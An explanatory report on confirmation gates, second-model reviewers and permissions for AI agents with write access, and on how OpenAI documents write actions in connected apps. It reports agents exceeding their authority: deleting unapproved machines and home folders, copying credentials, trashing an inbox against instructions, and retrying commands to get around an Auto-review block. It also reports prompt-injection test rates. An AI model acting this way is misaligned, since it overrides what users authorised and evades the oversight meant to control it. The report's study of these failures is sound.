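OpenAI has continued to publish confirmation recall. It introduced what it called an improved version of the test alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking, so results from before and after March 2026 are not directly comparable. The later figures come from the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), all published by OpenAI. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* covers three models, the most capable of which is Sol.

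| Model or product | Date | General | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| *New version of the test* | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
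| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

General recall has barely moved, although the models improved greatly at almost everything else over the same period. Scoring errors may explain part of this, as they did for ChatGPT agent, in which case even an ideal model would fall short of 100%. Reasonable people may also disagree about whether the assistant should ask in some cases.

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on critical actions. Its recall of 98% means that it failed to ask for confirmation before about one in 50 of the financial transactions in the test, while GPT-5.5 asked every time. OpenAI does not report the number of cases, so the difference could be due to chance. But in separate tests on coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it rarely did so.

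OpenAI has also tested whether models can reverse their own changes after a long session while leaving the user's work alone. An assistant that could do this reliably would need to ask for confirmation less often. GPT-5.4 Thinking reversed its changes perfectly in 18% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 52%. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work in 57% of cases. The cases were deliberately difficult, but these rates are far too low to justify relying on reversal instead of a confirmation gate.

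### What happens with and without a confirmation policy

Recall measures whether a model asks for confirmation, but it doesn't measure how much harm this prevents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. OpenAI placed models in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging and sales systems, and gave them tasks with vague instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI then counted how often each model caused an unintended outcome, first without a confirmation policy and then with the one users get by default.

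| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

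For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unintended outcomes by 57%, a large benefit but well short of the 90% that OpenAI estimated for Operator. The two figures measure different things, since OpenAI deliberately made the newer tasks difficult, while Operator's 100 requests were ordinary. The 57% reduction also depends on what happens after a model asks for confirmation, which OpenAI does not describe.

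The policy worked best on transactions, where Sol's rate fell by about four-fifths. A purchase has an obvious final step at which the model can stop. The policy was less effective against data leaks, with no clear difference for GPT-6 Astra. A leak can happen during routine work, for example when a model pastes too much into a shared document, and there may be no obvious decision point.

Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it. A model that makes fewer errors (a lower *b* in the formula) can be safer than one with a good gate, and it doesn't depend on the user paying attention. The gate also has fewer errors to catch. Astra's overall rate fell by only 0.4 percentage points when OpenAI added the policy, so if the policy caused many extra questions, Astra's users would benefit less from answering them.

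### Replacing the user with a second model

OpenAI now also uses *Auto-review*, a gate that does not depend on the user. A second model checks certain commands before they run. If it considers one unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the first model not to try anything similar. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Auto-review reduced the rate of unsafe outcomes on an internal computer-use test from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra.

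Boredom doesn't affect a second model's reviews, but the model has to infer what the user wanted. OpenAI tested Auto-review for *dots*, agents launched in September 2026 that run continuously and can follow up by email, text message or Slack. It altered recordings of its employees' dots so that an action became unacceptable, for example by deleting the part of a message in which the user had allowed it. Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorized, which is when asking the user would help most.

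In this test, OpenAI measured how many unacceptable actions Auto-review blocked. It also replayed 5,000 unaltered requests to see how many the reviewer would deny. Most of those requests were presumably legitimate, so the denial rate is a rough measure of needless interruptions. The system cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent don't include such a measure.

Blocking an action helps only if the model that attempted it doesn't then get around the block. OpenAI tested this by starting models at the point where Auto-review had just rejected an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command. Astra did not try to in any run, even though OpenAI had deliberately left some of the reviewers easy to evade.

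Dots still ask the user to confirm some actions, under a policy written for them. Watch mode would make little sense for an agent meant to work while the user is asleep, so more depends on the agent pausing for approval at the right times. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for approval. OpenAI revised the policy and repeated some of the tests, including ones in which the user had told a dot never to ask permission. It reports that the changes fixed the problems in those scenarios. In another test, the user's permission changed during a task, and dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases where the change was explicit.

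## What happens when agents with write access are in use

OpenAI ran the tests in the previous section itself, on tasks it had chosen. In ordinary use, an agent works on whatever people give it, and the person meant to confirm its actions may be tired, busy or absent. Researchers have begun to measure what happens under these conditions, mostly with coding agents.

### How many actions are irreversible

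The largest measurement is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface that outside developers use to build Claude into their products. Claude then judged each call in context, including how risky it was, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo it. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

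That is about 8,000 actions, and presumably somebody wanted most of them. The figure measures how often agents take irreversible actions, whether or not those actions are mistakes.

The 0.8% figure is also a rate per call, and a single task can involve many calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 calls would take 0.4 irreversible actions on average. These actions are probably spread very unevenly across agents. A coding agent can edit many files without doing anything permanent, while a customer service agent may send a message in every conversation. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and sampling by call gives extra weight to work with many small steps. An assistant that mainly handles email could have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

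Waghmare and Sufi classed about 21% of the published tools they catalogued as irreversible, while Anthropic's figure for tool calls was 0.8%. Their definitions differ, but the gap is large. A reviewer who counts a feature's irreversible tools learns what it can do, but very little about how often users will have it take irreversible actions.

Anthropic also estimates that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. The second figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic could not tell real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security exercises.

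### How often agents exceed their authority

Even if an agent's action is harmless and easy to undo, the user may not have authorized it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents take unauthorized actions. They collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the user's request, what counted as completing it, and at least one action the request did not cover. In one task, a user asks for help with a code error and lets the agent read a forum but not post there from the user's account. In one run, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code, then gave the user the correct fix.

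Zhang and colleagues ran four models on every task, using three agent programs and two levels of reasoning effort. The agent took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% with GLM 5.3. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall. The rate was nearly the same, at 19.1%, among runs in which the agent completed the task.

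Zhang and colleagues' results are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often a user will have trouble. They write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them, but the study's design does not support that. They built every task around a known type of failure, added some pressure to repeat it, and deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible, though a real product might have blocked it. But the count could be too low for these tasks, because it includes only the actions they had listed in advance. The tasks also had a five-minute limit.

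Agents showed little sign of taking more care when an unauthorized action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the action would cause such harm in one version but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it would and 20.8% where it would not, a difference small enough to be chance.

In another set of pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under a malicious injection (17.6%). The ordinary pressure might come from an old note in the agent's memory or a message from someone else. Some of the unauthorized actions did not need write access. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash was supposed to find a target figure in its own workspace, but it searched outside it and read a private finance file.

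Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the others. Asking may have helped, but the runs in which agents asked could also have differed in other ways. The user was a simulation that refused every unauthorized action an agent proposed, whereas real people are much more likely to agree to them.

For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI looked for similar behaviour in its employees' coding work. It took partial recordings of real sessions and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue each one from the same point. A simulator produced the results of their tool calls, so nothing real changed. Another model rated the last step for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring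 system.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use of Sol. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible, especially at the highest reasoning settings. Because its employees use those settings heavily, OpenAI cautions against treating the results as a direct measure of what happens outside the company. The newer GPT-6 Astra did much better than Sol in OpenAI's workplace tests, so these findings may already be too pessimistic for people who use Astra.

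### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people get so many permission requests that they stop looking at them closely. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were fine. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they are willing to turn down some requests. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and there are far fewer plans to read than commands.

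Anthropic tested people's attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

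Auto mode, in which a second model checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

People would probably be more careful with their own projects, since the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its own product. Attention fell during a session even though the stakes stayed the same, so low stakes do not explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. If Operator's users had been as inattentive as these testers, its confirmations would have failed to catch about 4.4 of an estimated 5 harmful errors per 100 tasks.

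Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. It used a model to look for harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, caused by an action the user had not explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. The rates across all sessions are probably much lower. The comparison may also overstate the risk of manual approval, because people may choose it for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

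Many users turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. In its earlier study, Anthropic found that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Anthropic interpreted that rise as trust building steadily. It noted that experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may be supervising differently. It therefore advises governments not to require human approval for every action. *Let the Agent Do It?* points to a less reassuring explanation, that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

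*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period in 11,429 code reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Their approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general. The rise also tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, which makes better models an unlikely explanation.

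### What people approve outside software

Many people who use an assistant for email and shopping are not programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had requested.

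One group had to approve or deny every action. A second group saw only the actions a model passed on to them, which included all seven unrequested actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Unrequested action | Approvals when asked about everything | Approvals when asked under own rules |
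|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 31 of 31 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 | 17 of 29 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 15 of 23 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 17 of 23 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 | 15 of 31 |

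People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. The permanent deletion got as many approvals as the $12 insurance. The groups were small, but there is no sign that people treated an irreversible action as a special case. They were most wary of the public post, which strangers could have seen immediately.

Setting rules in advance made things worse. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was ready to act, and they then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. Counting the unrequested actions that their rules allowed or blocked automatically as well, 60% went ahead. Yan does not isolate the reason, but participants may have felt that writing the rules had already brought the remaining requests under control.

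Not every approval was a mistake, since a traveler might be glad that the assistant had called the airport without being asked. The simulation also involved no real money or messages. But the requests described each action in plain language, including the amount or recipient, and participants saw at most 18 of them. A product with vaguer requests, or many more of them, could easily do worse.

### Incidents from 2026

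Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent could search and delete her email by running commands on her Mac mini. The only safeguard was a sentence in the conversation. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes her screenshot of the chat. One of the agent's commands, labeled "Nuclear option", was to trash everything in the inbox from before February 15 that was not on its keep list. Yue's messages in the chat did not stop the agent.

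Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered emails the agent moved there. Her safeguard failed, but the harm may have been largely reversible. The story is based on her own posts and screenshots, as are Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* and TechBriefly's article.

Other users have lost files for good. After the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases, The Decoder reported. The users had turned on Full Access Mode and were running the agent without a sandbox, which would have limited the files it could reach. OpenAI said the model tried to redefine `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Two developers had already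 complained publicly about losing files they could not recover. An approval request might not have prevented the deletions, because a command that deletes `$HOME` could look like routine cleanup to someone who had just seen the model set up a temporary folder.

An agent can also treat approval for one action as approval for another. In a case from OpenAI's internal monitoring, an employee authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, shut down the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It stopped when the employee objected, and later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. Nothing outside the model limited the approval to the machines the employee had named. This account comes from OpenAI's summary, not from the employee.

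In a second internal case, a remote job could not read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied access tokens to another machine so that the job could run. The user had asked it to keep the job going but had not authorized this. Sol deleted nothing. A company can cancel exposed tokens, but it can't be sure nobody used them before then.

Some gates work, though the mistakes they prevent are rarely reported. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the employee what to do. In another case, it flagged commands that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of specialized chips.

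### Why incidents do not give a rate

Calculating how often agents cause harm requires the number of harmful actions and the total number of actions. Public incidents provide neither number, and nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Where the outcome was known, the harm was permanent in 40% of cases, repairable with substantial effort in 29%, and easy to repair in 31%. Permanent losses are probably overrepresented, because people who can quickly restore a file have little reason to report the incident. Silent leaks are probably underrepresented, because the victim may never find out.

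*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) compared public complaints with users' experience. The researchers searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described a failure, which they sorted into 23 types. They then showed examples to 73 experienced users and asked whether the same thing had happened to them. How often a type of failure appeared on Reddit had essentially no relationship to how many users had experienced it (the rank correlation was 0.031, where 1 would be a perfect match).

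People's memories were not much better, as only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of this kind before they saw the examples. Participants also expected the most serious types to be the hardest to notice, which is another reason to think public reports miss some of the worst cases.

Incidents are more useful for showing why safeguards fail. Zhong and colleagues found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, allows whatever code is in that file to run. One user of the coding tool Cursor had turned off its delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

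The reports also show that written instructions can fail. In 38 cases the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 an instruction dropped out of its working memory during a long session. Yet when Mittal and colleagues asked people what they would change after a failure, those who had experienced one most often proposed better instructions. They proposed permissions more often when an agent had overstepped its authority. Permissions would have protected Yue's inbox better than instructions did.

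### From coding agents to consumer assistants

Most of this evidence comes from programmers, and coding differs from email or shopping in ways that affect the results. Programmers can test code before releasing it. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, so users in those fields may find it harder to catch mistakes. Code also often has a version history, which a delivered email lacks. A low rate of irreversible actions among coding agents is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that sends messages.

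A coding agent can often run any command on a computer, so a single mistake can delete a home directory. Claude's Gmail connection has a short list of tools, none of which can reach those files. Judging an assistant with only an email connection by incidents involving coding agents would therefore overstate its risk of deleting files.

Approval fatigue may differ too. Claude Code can ask a programmer to approve hundreds of commands a day, while an assistant that sends three emails might ask only three times. People may read those three requests carefully, especially if they name the recipient. Yan's participants stopped 60% of unrequested actions when asked about each one, far more than the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but fatigue is clearly not the only reason people approve actions they didn't request,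 since Yan's participants approved many of them after only a few requests.

Some remedies for coding agents also do not transfer well. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo it. In eight of 11 tests with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. A drafts folder gives an email assistant similar protection, but only until the message is sent.

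Companies are applying lessons from coding to other products. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety figures it published with the announcement cover only Claude Code. A trained reviewer can often recognize a dangerous shell command, but may miss an email to the wrong client without knowing who the right client is.

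## How OpenAI documented each step from reading to acting

Someone deciding whether to let an assistant send email wants to know how often it makes mistakes in that product, and evidence from coding agents is a poor substitute. Developers can publish these error rates when they launch a feature. OpenAI dates both its safety documents and its release notes, so anyone can check what it published when it added each capability. It published detailed test results for its browser agents, but when it later added write actions to connected apps, it published little more than a notice.

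| Date | New power | Default setting | Document | Safety test results in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator clicks and types in a web browser | Asks before steps such as buying or sending | System card | Yes |
| March 2025 | Developers can use Operator's model in their own products, even outside a browser | Same trained confirmations, but developers can change the model's instructions | Section added to the card | In words, without scores |
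| May 2025 | None (Operator gets a new model) | Unchanged | Addendum | Yes |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent adds a terminal and connected data sources | Asks before consequential steps; memory off | System card | Yes |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT can use write tools from any MCP server in developer mode | Off until the user turns it on; asks before writes | Developer guide with warnings | None found |
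| March 2026 | Drafting email, creating documents and setting up meetings in Google and Microsoft apps | Off until a workplace administrator turns it on | Release note and help articles | None in the note |
| April 2026 | Sending email from shared Outlook mailboxes | Off until an administrator turns it on | Release note | None |
| June 5, 2026 | Sending email from a chat on the web | Asks the user to allow it | Social media post | None |
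| June 19, 2026 | Uploading files and other actions in Slack | Off until an administrator turns it on | Release note and help article | None in the note |

Two topic searches of OpenAI's deployment safety site found no card on write actions in connected apps. But some cards for individual models include relevant tests, so the last five rows do not mean that OpenAI never tested the behaviour.

### Four documents for the browser agents

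OpenAI first offered Operator only to US subscribers on its Pro plan, according to its *Introducing Operator* (2025), and published the system card on the same day. Besides confirmations, the card covers attempts by outside testers in 20 countries to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI's own check of whether the model could obtain computing power for itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the testers may have missed the worst problems because it had advised them to avoid tasks that could do real harm.

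In March 2025, OpenAI opened Operator's model to selected developers. The section it added at that time contains one score, 38.1% on OSWorld, which tests how well a model carries out tasks on a full computer. OpenAI took this score to mean the model was not yet very reliable outside a browser, and recommended human oversight there.

Testers also looked for sensitive tasks on which the model failed to ask for confirmation. OpenAI reports only that the existing safeguards helped and that mistakes were still possible. A developer could not tell from this whether confirmation recall outside a browser was closer to 90% or 50%.

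The section is still a useful precedent because OpenAI looked for new risks when it changed who could use the model and where, even though the model was the same. It also responded to what it found, for example by giving developers a ready-made way to run the model in an isolated environment.

The May 2025 addendum covers an update that gave Operator a new model but no new powers. OpenAI notes that Operator still had no terminal of its own. OpenAI repeated the earlier tests of confirmations, refusals and prompt injection. The new model was susceptible in 20% of the prompt injection scenarios, compared with 23% for the old one. Because most of the tests already existed, OpenAI could show what had changed in only five pages.

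ChatGPT agent combined a new model with new capabilities, and its system card reports mixed results compared with the o3 version of Operator. The agent resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak sensitive data, compared with 75% for Operator. In the same table, OpenAI reports that the agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages 95% of the time, compared with 89% for Operator. A company could use these results to decide which files to connect to the agent.

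Three weeks later OpenAI made the agent available to its Enterprise and Edu customers. The release note describes an agent that can fill in forms and edit spreadsheets "while keeping you in control", and refers readers to an FAQ. It does not mention that the agent had done worse than its predecessor on one kind of leak.

### Write tools in connected apps

ChatGPT's connections to other services were at first mainly for looking things up. In November 2025, OpenAI was still launching connections that could only fetch information, including one to the payments company Stripe.

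Developer mode was an early exception. The Decoder reported that it gave Plus and Pro subscribers read and write tools from MCP servers. InfoQ (2025) gives the example of updating tickets in Jira, a program for tracking projects, and notes that users could inspect the data in each tool call. OpenAI warned of prompt injection, mistaken writes and malicious servers, but the warnings did not include how common these problems were. In an online discussion of the launch, Willison called the mode dangerous and doubted that people would pay much attention to the warnings.

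In October 2025, OpenAI let whole organizations build and publish connections with write tools. In December, it added a ready-made connection through which ChatGPT could create Jira issues and trigger workflows. In the release note, OpenAI states that users approve all actions in the chat, but it does not discuss what a workflow might do once it starts, such as notifying dozens of people or changing other records.

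OpenAI released write actions for Google and Microsoft apps on March 13, 2026. In two short paragraphs, it told workplace customers what ChatGPT could now do, where an administrator could turn the actions on, and which Microsoft permissions might need approval.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had asked administrators at Microsoft customers to approve broader permissions for several apps, explaining that approval would not turn on any new actions. A company could therefore grant the permissions before ChatGPT had a tool that used them. Anyone writing a rule that uses write access to trigger documentation would need to decide whether it applies when the customer grants permission, when the developer releases the tool, or when an administrator turns the tool on.

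The March note mentions drafting email but not sending it. On April 8 OpenAI added the ability to send plain-text email from a shared Outlook mailbox, such as a customer support team's. ChatGPT could also cancel and delete events on shared calendars. A mistaken email could now reach customers in the whole team's name, and a deleted event could affect colleagues who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI told administrators to review the permissions and action controls before turning these actions on, but did not say how often ChatGPT chose the wrong mailbox, recipient or event.

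People using ChatGPT on the web could send email starting in June. OpenAI's June 5 post, reproduced by TheWinCentral, announced that users could do this without leaving the conversation. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a trial in which the user had to choose "Allow" before the message was sent. The feature worked only with Gmail and Outlook and could not send attachments. It therefore could not have attached the wrong file, but it could still have pasted confidential text into a message.

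Later that month, OpenAI let workplaces turn on new actions in Slack. ChatGPT could join a channel, create a reminder, upload a file or update the user's profile. Some of these actions could do much more harm than others. A reminder for the wrong day may only inconvenience the user, but a salary spreadsheet uploaded to the wrong channel could reach hundreds of colleagues within seconds. OpenAI listed the actions in a single sentence of its release note and told administrators to choose which to allow.

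### New models, new tools and dots

The four documents for the browser agents all cover either a new model or an existing model that OpenAI was offering to developers for the first time. The write actions later added to ChatGPT did not depend on a particular new model. How much OpenAI documents therefore seems to depend more on whether it is releasing a model than on what the product can do. This would explain why a model change that added no powers got five pages of test results, while the ability to send email from a team's mailbox got a paragraph.

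There is a reasonable case for treating connected apps differently from Operator. Software can enforce the approval step in a connected app, while Operator relied on the model's judgement, so a failure to ask is less likely in a connected app. But the software cannot check whether the message has the right recipient.

OpenAI has also tested a product built on an existing model: its always-on dots run on GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). On launch day, OpenAI published a separate article on the dots' safeguards, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which covers custom rules and a second check before a dot acts. OpenAI has also published results from its tests of dots' approval requests and Auto-review, which shows that it can test a product's approval system separately from the model's general abilities.

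On December 2, dots became available on the Plus plan worldwide and were on by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. On the same day, Plus subscribers in the United States got access to Wallet, which lets them complete purchases in ChatGPT after approving them, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

In its release note for Wallet, OpenAI warns that approving a purchase does not confirm the order, and tells users to check for the merchant's confirmation. This is useful advice, since someone could otherwise wait for a train ticket that the assistant failed to buy. The advice would be more useful with an estimate of how often approved purchases fail or go through twice.

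### Elevated Risk labels and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has also tried to use the product itself to inform people about risk. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes two measures that OpenAI introduced in February 2026, both mainly in response to prompt injection.

OpenAI puts an *Elevated Risk label* on features with risks that it believes the industry has not yet fully addressed. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the setting that gives the coding agent internet access. The same screen explains what the setting changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. Developer mode also carries the label.

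The label's main advantage is that users see it while deciding whether to turn the feature on, when few would stop to look for a system card. But it has only one level and does not indicate how likely an attack is to succeed. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once better safeguards have made the risk acceptable for general use. It has not published a threshold, so outsiders cannot check whether a feature has met it.

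In its announcement, OpenAI refers to "network-related capabilities" and is concerned that private data might leak. It does not mention write actions as a category. An assistant that can delete records from a company's internal database might therefore not get a label, although a mistake could destroy the only copy. Codex, however, gets a label for internet access even if the developer only wants it to look up documentation.

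*Lockdown Mode* is an optional setting that restricts features an attacker could use to get data out of ChatGPT. When it is on, ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, so no live request leaves the network OpenAI controls. This guards against web addresses that carry private data, a risk that a test based on write access misses. OpenAI first offered the mode to workplace customers, for people such as executives and security teams, and extended it to personal accounts in June 2026.

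OpenAI's list of restricted features includes live web access, images in responses, live connections to apps, file downloads and agent mode. Several of these only retrieve content, so the list also shows that OpenAI considers some forms of reading risky enough to switch off for its most cautious users.

Lockdown Mode also needs less testing than a trained behaviour. OpenAI has to measure how often a model asks for confirmation, because the model will sometimes fail to ask. If the software blocks all live web requests, OpenAI has no comparable failure rate to report, although someone should still check that the block works.

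This assurance does not cover every write action, because workplace administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, stay available in Lockdown Mode. If an administrator leaves email sending on for the sales team, an injected instruction could still lead ChatGPT to propose a harmful message. The announcement does not specify which write actions are safe to keep or report how often attacks succeed through the remaining apps.

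### Whether the existing documents are enough

OpenAI could reply that customers already have what they need. Release notes and help articles explain what a feature does, administrators decide whether to allow it, and each major model has a system card. On this view, a separate safety document for every new button in Slack would mostly repeat existing material and have few readers.

This reply is partly convincing, because an administrator who leaves email sending off does not need to know its error rate. OpenAI also lets administrators of Enterprise and Edu workplaces turn individual actions on and off, which can protect a company better than any document. For example, an administrator can let ChatGPT read a team's shared mail but not answer it.

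Administrators still have to decide how to use these controls. Before allowing sending from a shared mailbox, for example, they have to weigh the time saved against the chance of a bad email, and OpenAI's release notes cover only the first. In its guidance for administrators, OpenAI warns that model errors during write actions could cause data loss. It doesn't give a rate, even though an administrator would act very differently if this happened once in 100 actions than if it happened once in a million.

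The controls also have gaps. When an administrator updates a custom connection, new actions stay off until someone approves them, but a modified action keeps its earlier setting. An action approved when it could only add a comment might therefore stay on after its developer expands it to edit the whole record. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the shared agents that employees build for their colleagues require human approval for write actions by default, but an agent's author, who may not be an administrator, can change this.

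Protective defaults are also less common outside large organizations. In November 2025, OpenAI's connections were off by default for Enterprise customers but on by default for its smaller Business customers. People with personal accounts have no administrator, so they have to make the same judgement themselves, usually with less time and expertise.

Help articles are useful for explaining current settings but make a poor historical record, because OpenAI rewrites them when the product changes, as it did when it renamed the app permissions. A customer investigating a mistaken email from June might find only the rules that apply in December. OpenAI dates its release notes, and it marked the March 2025 section of the Operator card with the day it was added.

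The reply is strongest on model cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking came out in the same month as the Google and Microsoft write actions and includes confirmation recall for high-stakes messages. The later card for GPT-6 Astra goes further, with tests in realistic email, messaging and sales software. Tests like these cover many products at once, and a better model can make all those products safer.

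A model card still leaves out much of what matters about a particular feature. The March release note does not mention the GPT-5.4 card or specify which models could use the new actions. OpenAI also cannot easily cover later features in a model card, and neither the card nor its tests can cover the wording of an approval request that nobody has designed yet. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month before developer mode, and OpenAI describes the GPT-5 card as focusing mainly on two versions of the model.

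OpenAI's documentation may not cover some risks of the shared mailbox feature. A model that always asks before sending might still pick the team's address when the user meant to write from their own. Whether the user catches the mistake depends on how clearly the approval request displays the sender. OpenAI could measure how often people notice a wrong sender and publish the result in a document shorter than the o3 addendum.

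### Anthropic, Google and the AI Agent Index

OpenAI's approach to connected apps resembles Anthropic's. Anthropic's help article on sending email from Claude has a warning about Auto mode but no miss rate. Anthropic has published miss rates for Claude Code, so it too seems to have tested its coding agent more openly than its email connection.

Google offers less to compare. In TechRadar's June trial, Gemini, Google's assistant, replied that it could not send email. Assistants are sometimes wrong about their own abilities, so this is weak evidence of what the product could do. It also doesn't show how Google would document such a feature. Google did publish a system card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates a browser much as Operator did.

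That card is one of four that Staufer and colleagues found for the 30 products in their AI Agent Index, and two of the other three were OpenAI's. By that standard, OpenAI had published an unusual amount. Its later silence on app connections stands out partly because its earlier cards were so detailed, while many other developers have no such cards for comparison.

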